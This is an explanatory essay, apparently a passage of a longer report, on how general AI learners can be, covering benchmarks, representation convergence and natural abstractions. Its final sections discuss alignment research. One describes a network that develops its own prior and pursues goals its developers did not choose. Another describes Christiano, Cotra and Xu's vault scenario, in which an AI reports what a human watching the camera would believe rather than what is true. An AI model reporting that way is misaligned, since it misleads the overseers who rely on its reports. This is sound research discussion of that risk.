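Hassabis's claim about learning anything computable goes too far if taken literally. A brain resembles a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) in that a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program. But discovering a program from its output is harder than running it. For any learner that a computer could imitate, Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence that the learner never learns to predict, even with more time, memory and data. A learner can in principle handle every sequence whose program runs within a time limit fixed in advance, though trying all the programs would take far too long. LeCun is therefore right that people are not universal learners, but Hassabis never said they were, and the useful question is how wide a range of environments one system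 can learn.

### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an intelligent system should specialise in a narrow range of tasks. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform it on those. They compare this to evolution, where an animal with traits for many environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them. They also point to negative transfer, where training a network on one task makes it worse at another. In their view, different AI systems should handle tasks as different as protein folding and folding laundry.

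The energy argument assumes that tasks share nothing. In the earlier example of Baxter's formula, one system could learn 100 related tasks from about 2,000 units of data, while 100 specialists starting from scratch would need about 101,000. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. Whether specialists do better therefore depends on how much structure real tasks share. Teney and colleagues' results from tuning small transformers suggest that English and computer code share much more than arithmetic and bracket-checking do.

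A large model can also specialise internally. Many language models process each piece of input with only a subset of their weights, so different parts of the network handle different material. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as evidence for specialisation. To a user, though, such a model is one system that does many things, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a system.

They don't think their argument conflicts with Sutton's. As computing power grows, engineers may need to know less about proteins to build a good protein-folding system, but they say the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

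They propose that the field aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at anything people do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns, and leave open which tasks count as useful. Hassabis could accept most of this, because a system that quickly learned to beat people at everything they do would be general in the ordinary sense of the word, whether it was one model or a collection of specialists.

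### Two ways to measure generality

Legg and Hutter's universal measure, from 2007, gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. If the shortest program for chess takes 2,000 bits, then perfect play adds at most 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ to the score.

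Goldfeder and colleagues call this goal infeasible because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. But the measure doesn't require that, since complex environments carry so little weight that an agent can fail in almost all of them and still score well. A more serious problem is that the complicated tasks people care about most also have almost no effect on the score. Nobody can compute the score exactly, and Leike and Hutter showed that, with a suitable choice of machine, an agent that does nothing can score near the maximum.

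In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill alone shows little about a system's intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has seen. If two players reach the same standard at a new game, one after playing it ten times and the other after a million, Chollet's measure ranks the first far higher, unless she already knew a very similar game.

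Legg and Hutter's measure gives an agent full credit for performing well, wherever its inductive bias came from, whereas Chollet's gives less credit for a skill if the system started with knowledge that made it easy. To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet therefore needed a test that relied on the same few priors for everyone. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles are meant to require only basic ideas about objects, number, geometry and goals, much like Spelke's core knowledge.

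| Version | Early results | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% for the winner of a 2020 competition | 76% to 88% for a version of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, depending on computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Single figures for the best models at its release | 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Under 1% for leading models at its release in March | |

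The third version replaces the puzzles with unfamiliar games without instructions and compares the number of actions a player needs with the number people need. The models that scored under 1% are several generations older than today's.

These results show how quickly models can overcome a weakness once developers know about it, but they are harder to interpret as measurements of intelligence in Chollet's sense. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles for the first version. By Chollet's definition, that experience should reduce the credit for a high score, but there is no agreed way to calculate by how much.

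### One model across mathematics

Mathematics can test range without relying on either measure. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on 372 open problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) describes them as covering all of mathematics, from algebra and geometry to probability and logic. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, and the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

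*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for single exceptions to general claims. More broadly, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

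Few mathematicians work in both logic and probability, because the two fields use such different methods, but OpenAI did not need a separate system for each. This is strong evidence that one model's biases can suit a very wide range of abstract problems, and it counts against the prediction that a system covering many tasks will perform worse than narrow specialists.

The evidence about the limits of that range is weaker. OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems and published results on roughly 9% of them, but it has not said which ones the model failed to solve. The failures might be spread evenly or cluster in problems that need a kind of reasoning the model lacks. Mathematics also suits machine learning unusually well, because a computer can check a fully formal proof and a system can then practise without a person marking its work. Finally, people chose all the problems, based on a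 literature the model had probably learned from.

### Language models in robot bodies

Controlling a robot requires very different knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests how well language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

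The best of the nine models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that this model completed every attempt at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But none of them put any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. When they managed to lift a box onto a shelf, they always pressed it between the robot's palms rather than gripping it with the fingers.

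The models also had help, because a separate controller kept the robot balanced. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found that such help matters as much as the choice of model. When language models set a humanoid's motors directly or wrote their own controller, none got it to stand up from the floor. When they moved a robot arm directly, the best model finished only 5.5% of its tasks. The models did much better when they gave instructions to a network already trained to move the robot. Speed is one obstacle, because balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second and the models could give fewer than one. The researchers therefore had to pause the simulation while each model decided.

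Berman and colleagues also found evidence about how fast models adapt, which Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure. Most newer models did no better than older ones on their first attempt at balancing a pendulum or at playing a pinball-like game that was new to all the models. But they improved much more on later attempts, after seeing what had gone wrong.

General models now compete with networks designed for robots, but the two are good at different tasks. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, the earlier GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. It did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, and badly on tasks that needed precision, such as fitting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite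 pattern, so a few more precision tasks could have changed the ranking.

Long jobs are harder still. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026) reports a test of 16 complete workflows, such as preparing a drink in a café. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five of them with free-floating grippers and a movable camera. When the models had to control the arms and joints of a simulated robot, none of the nine finished any.

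So a model trained mostly on text and pictures acquires biases that help it plan for a body it has never had, but help much less with moving fingers. This fits the view of Goldfeder and colleagues that the best systems will combine specialised parts. However, the weakness may not last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second on its index of robot skills, ahead of every system designed for robots. On precision tasks, it found no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, followed by a 21-fold rise in the leading system's odds in three months.

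### Shepard's law of generalisation

Broad and narrow systems all have to learn about the same physical world. The psychologist Roger Shepard argued that this gives minds shared habits of generalisation. In a 1987 paper in *Science*, he proposed a law that he hoped would hold for all sentient organisms.

Suppose a bird eats a berry and finds it good. Other berries of about the same width are probably good too, but the bird doesn't know how wide the range of good berries is or where it begins and ends. If the range has width s and includes the first berry, with every position equally likely, then it also includes a berry that differs by d with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is larger than s. The bird has to average this over all the values s might have. If its prior for s is proportional to s × e^(−μs), where μ is a constant, the average is exactly

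e^(−μd).

The bird's willingness to generalise therefore falls by the same factor with each extra step of difference. If a berry 2 millimetres wider has half the chance of being good, one 4 millimetres wider has a quarter and one 6 millimetres wider an eighth. Shepard showed that many other priors for s give nearly the same curve.

Shepard tested the law on twelve sets of data from people and pigeons, including judgements of colours, shapes and speech sounds. Distance in the law means how different two things seem to the learner, which need not match any physical measurement. He estimated it by placing the items on a map, with items closer together if learners generalised more between them. This procedure doesn't assume any particular curve, but the curve relating generalisation to distance was close to exponential in all twelve cases.

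Shepard thought that evolution had built other universal features of the world into minds, such as the three dimensions of space. He also suggested that people see colour in three dimensions because natural light varies in three main ways. The colour example works less well, because many birds have four types of colour receptor and dogs have two, although they live under the same sunlight. The exponential law may be more widely shared because it rests on few assumptions, mainly that things with the same important property lie close together and that the learner doesn't know how far the property extends. If a learner knew the exact width of every range, its generalisation would decline with distance in a straight line instead of exponentially.

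### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola made a similar proposal about neural networks in 2024. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text are like different shadows of the same world, so a good enough learner should arrive at the same representation of that world from either.

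To measure the similarity, the researchers took about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same with each caption. For each picture, the researchers found the ten other pictures that the vision network placed closest to it and the ten captions that the language model placed closest to its caption, then counted how many of those pictures and captions belonged together. Two unrelated networks would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision networks, but even the best shared only about 16%. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

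They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that suit all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. They also noted exceptions. A picture can contain information that no caption conveys, and a system built for one narrow purpose may not need to represent anything else.

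Later work gives the hypothesis some support. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate one text model's lists of numbers into another's without showing it the same sentence in both. In the best cases the translations had a similarity of 0.92 to the correct lists, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. This would hardly be possible unless the two models arranged sentences in similar ways. But text models learn from much the same kinds of writing, so the result is stronger evidence that models become alike by sharing data than that they do so by sharing a world.

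Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins the same year. On inputs like those in their training data, the more accurate models resembled one another, while the weaker ones differed in various ways. On very different structures, almost all the models produced representations that contained little information. Convergence therefore seems to be limited to inputs similar to the training data.

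Two papers from 2026 question the original measurements. Sophia Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison of pictures and text with millions of examples, and the agreement fell sharply. Among a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a dog may be the only other dogs, so two networks will agree if both can recognise a dog. Among millions, they have to agree on which few of thousands of dogs are most like the first. Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. When they estimated this effect by shuffling the examples and subtracted it, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the networks still agreed on which items were neighbours.

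Together, these tests support a modest version of the hypothesis. Successful networks tend to sort things into similar broad groups, but the finer structure depends on the network and its data.

### Natural abstractions

In 2021, John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis to explain why different learners would use the same concepts. He claimed that for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that is relevant far from the system, as temperature and pressure do for a gas. He also claimed that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of learners will find and use roughly the same ones.

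Wentworth and David Lorell proved a theorem that supports the third claim. To illustrate it, suppose Alice draws two thousand marbles from a bag, returning each one before the next draw, and describes the bag by its share of white marbles. This share has two useful properties. Once Alice knows it, the first thousand draws tell her nothing more about the second thousand. She can also estimate it accurately from either set of a thousand draws.

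Bob forecasts the draws exactly as Alice does, but he describes the bag by some other hidden quantity. His quantity also accounts for the whole connection between the two sets of draws, so someone who knows it learns nothing about the second thousand from the first. By the theorem, Bob's quantity must determine Alice's share almost exactly, so her concept is implicit in his, whatever his is like. If his quantity left the share uncertain, the first thousand draws would reveal the share and change the forecast for the second thousand, even for someone who already knew his quantity. That would contradict the assumption that his quantity accounts for the whole connection.

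Wentworth and Lorell extended the result to cases where the conditions hold only approximately. They also showed that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee that one learner's concepts determine another's.

However, the theorem does not show that Bob can easily work out the share from his quantity, since he might store it in encrypted form. It also does not show that he would have any use for the share. When Finzi and colleagues gave models enough computing power to simulate a cellular automaton directly, the models no longer needed the moving patterns that weaker models had relied on. A much more capable learner might likewise do without some human concepts. Many of our concepts may also lack the two properties. Any large handful of marbles reveals the share of white ones, but it is less obvious what the equivalent of a handful would be for a concept like fairness.

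### Equal scores and different rules

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same forecasts everywhere. In practice, people can compare two learners only on the cases they have tested, and learners that agree on those can still disagree on others.

In 2020 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen showed how large the disagreement can be. They trained a hundred copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same design, initial training and examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of the last layer. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. But their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Some had evidently learned to say yes whenever the two sentences contained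 the same words, which had usually worked in training.

BERT is tiny by current standards, and larger models handle such sentences easily. But the same thing can happen wherever the training examples fit two rules equally well. Vafa and colleagues' network, for example, predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly without having a Newtonian bias.

### Priors that nobody can check

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2020 that such differences are a safety problem. Developers train a system on questions whose answers they know, then use it on questions where they can't check its answers, such as predictions about the distant future. The system's prior determines how it generalises to those questions, and that prior may differ from ours.

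In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model, trained on hospital records, that had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The records did show this pattern, because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide which patients to send home, patients with asthma could have died. A doctor who saw the pattern would have guessed the reason, because doctors find it very implausible that asthma protects the lungs.

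Christiano proposed a way to give a machine the benefit of such judgements. Let Z be a text of background assumptions, such as "patients with asthma received extra care". Its score is

log P(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where P(Z) is how plausible people find the text, and each term in the sum is the logarithm of the probability that people who accepted Z would give to the recorded outcome y for case x. Nobody could read millions of records, so networks would learn to imitate both kinds of judgement and then search for the text with the highest score. "Asthma protects the lungs" might fit the records as well as "patients with asthma received extra care". But if doctors find the second text a thousand times as plausible, it wins by a factor of a thousand, however many records there are. Other networks would then use the winning text to predict new cases as people would.

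The method works only for texts short enough for people to judge, so Christiano suggested that AI systems could help people evaluate longer ones. He also saw a danger in leaving an ordinary network's prior unchanged. That prior is weaker than a person's because it doesn't include logic or an understanding of causes, so training might favour a network that learns a better prior and reasons with that. The reasoning could serve goals the developers never chose, and they might not notice until the system encountered a new kind of case.

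Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a related problem in 2021. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners ask it whether the diamond is still there. During training, it could learn to report what it has worked out about the diamond, or to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. The two rules give different answers only when a thief deceives the owners, for example by putting a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. Training examples in which the owners know the truth therefore never change the odds between the rules. If the rule that predicts beliefs takes 20 fewer bits to describe, a simplicity prior makes it about a million times more probable than the other.

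Even if Wentworth is right and the system has the same concept of a diamond as its owners, it could still learn either rule, because a system that knows where the diamond is can learn to report what the owners would believe. Shared concepts would, however, make it easier for researchers to find what the system knows without relying on its answers.
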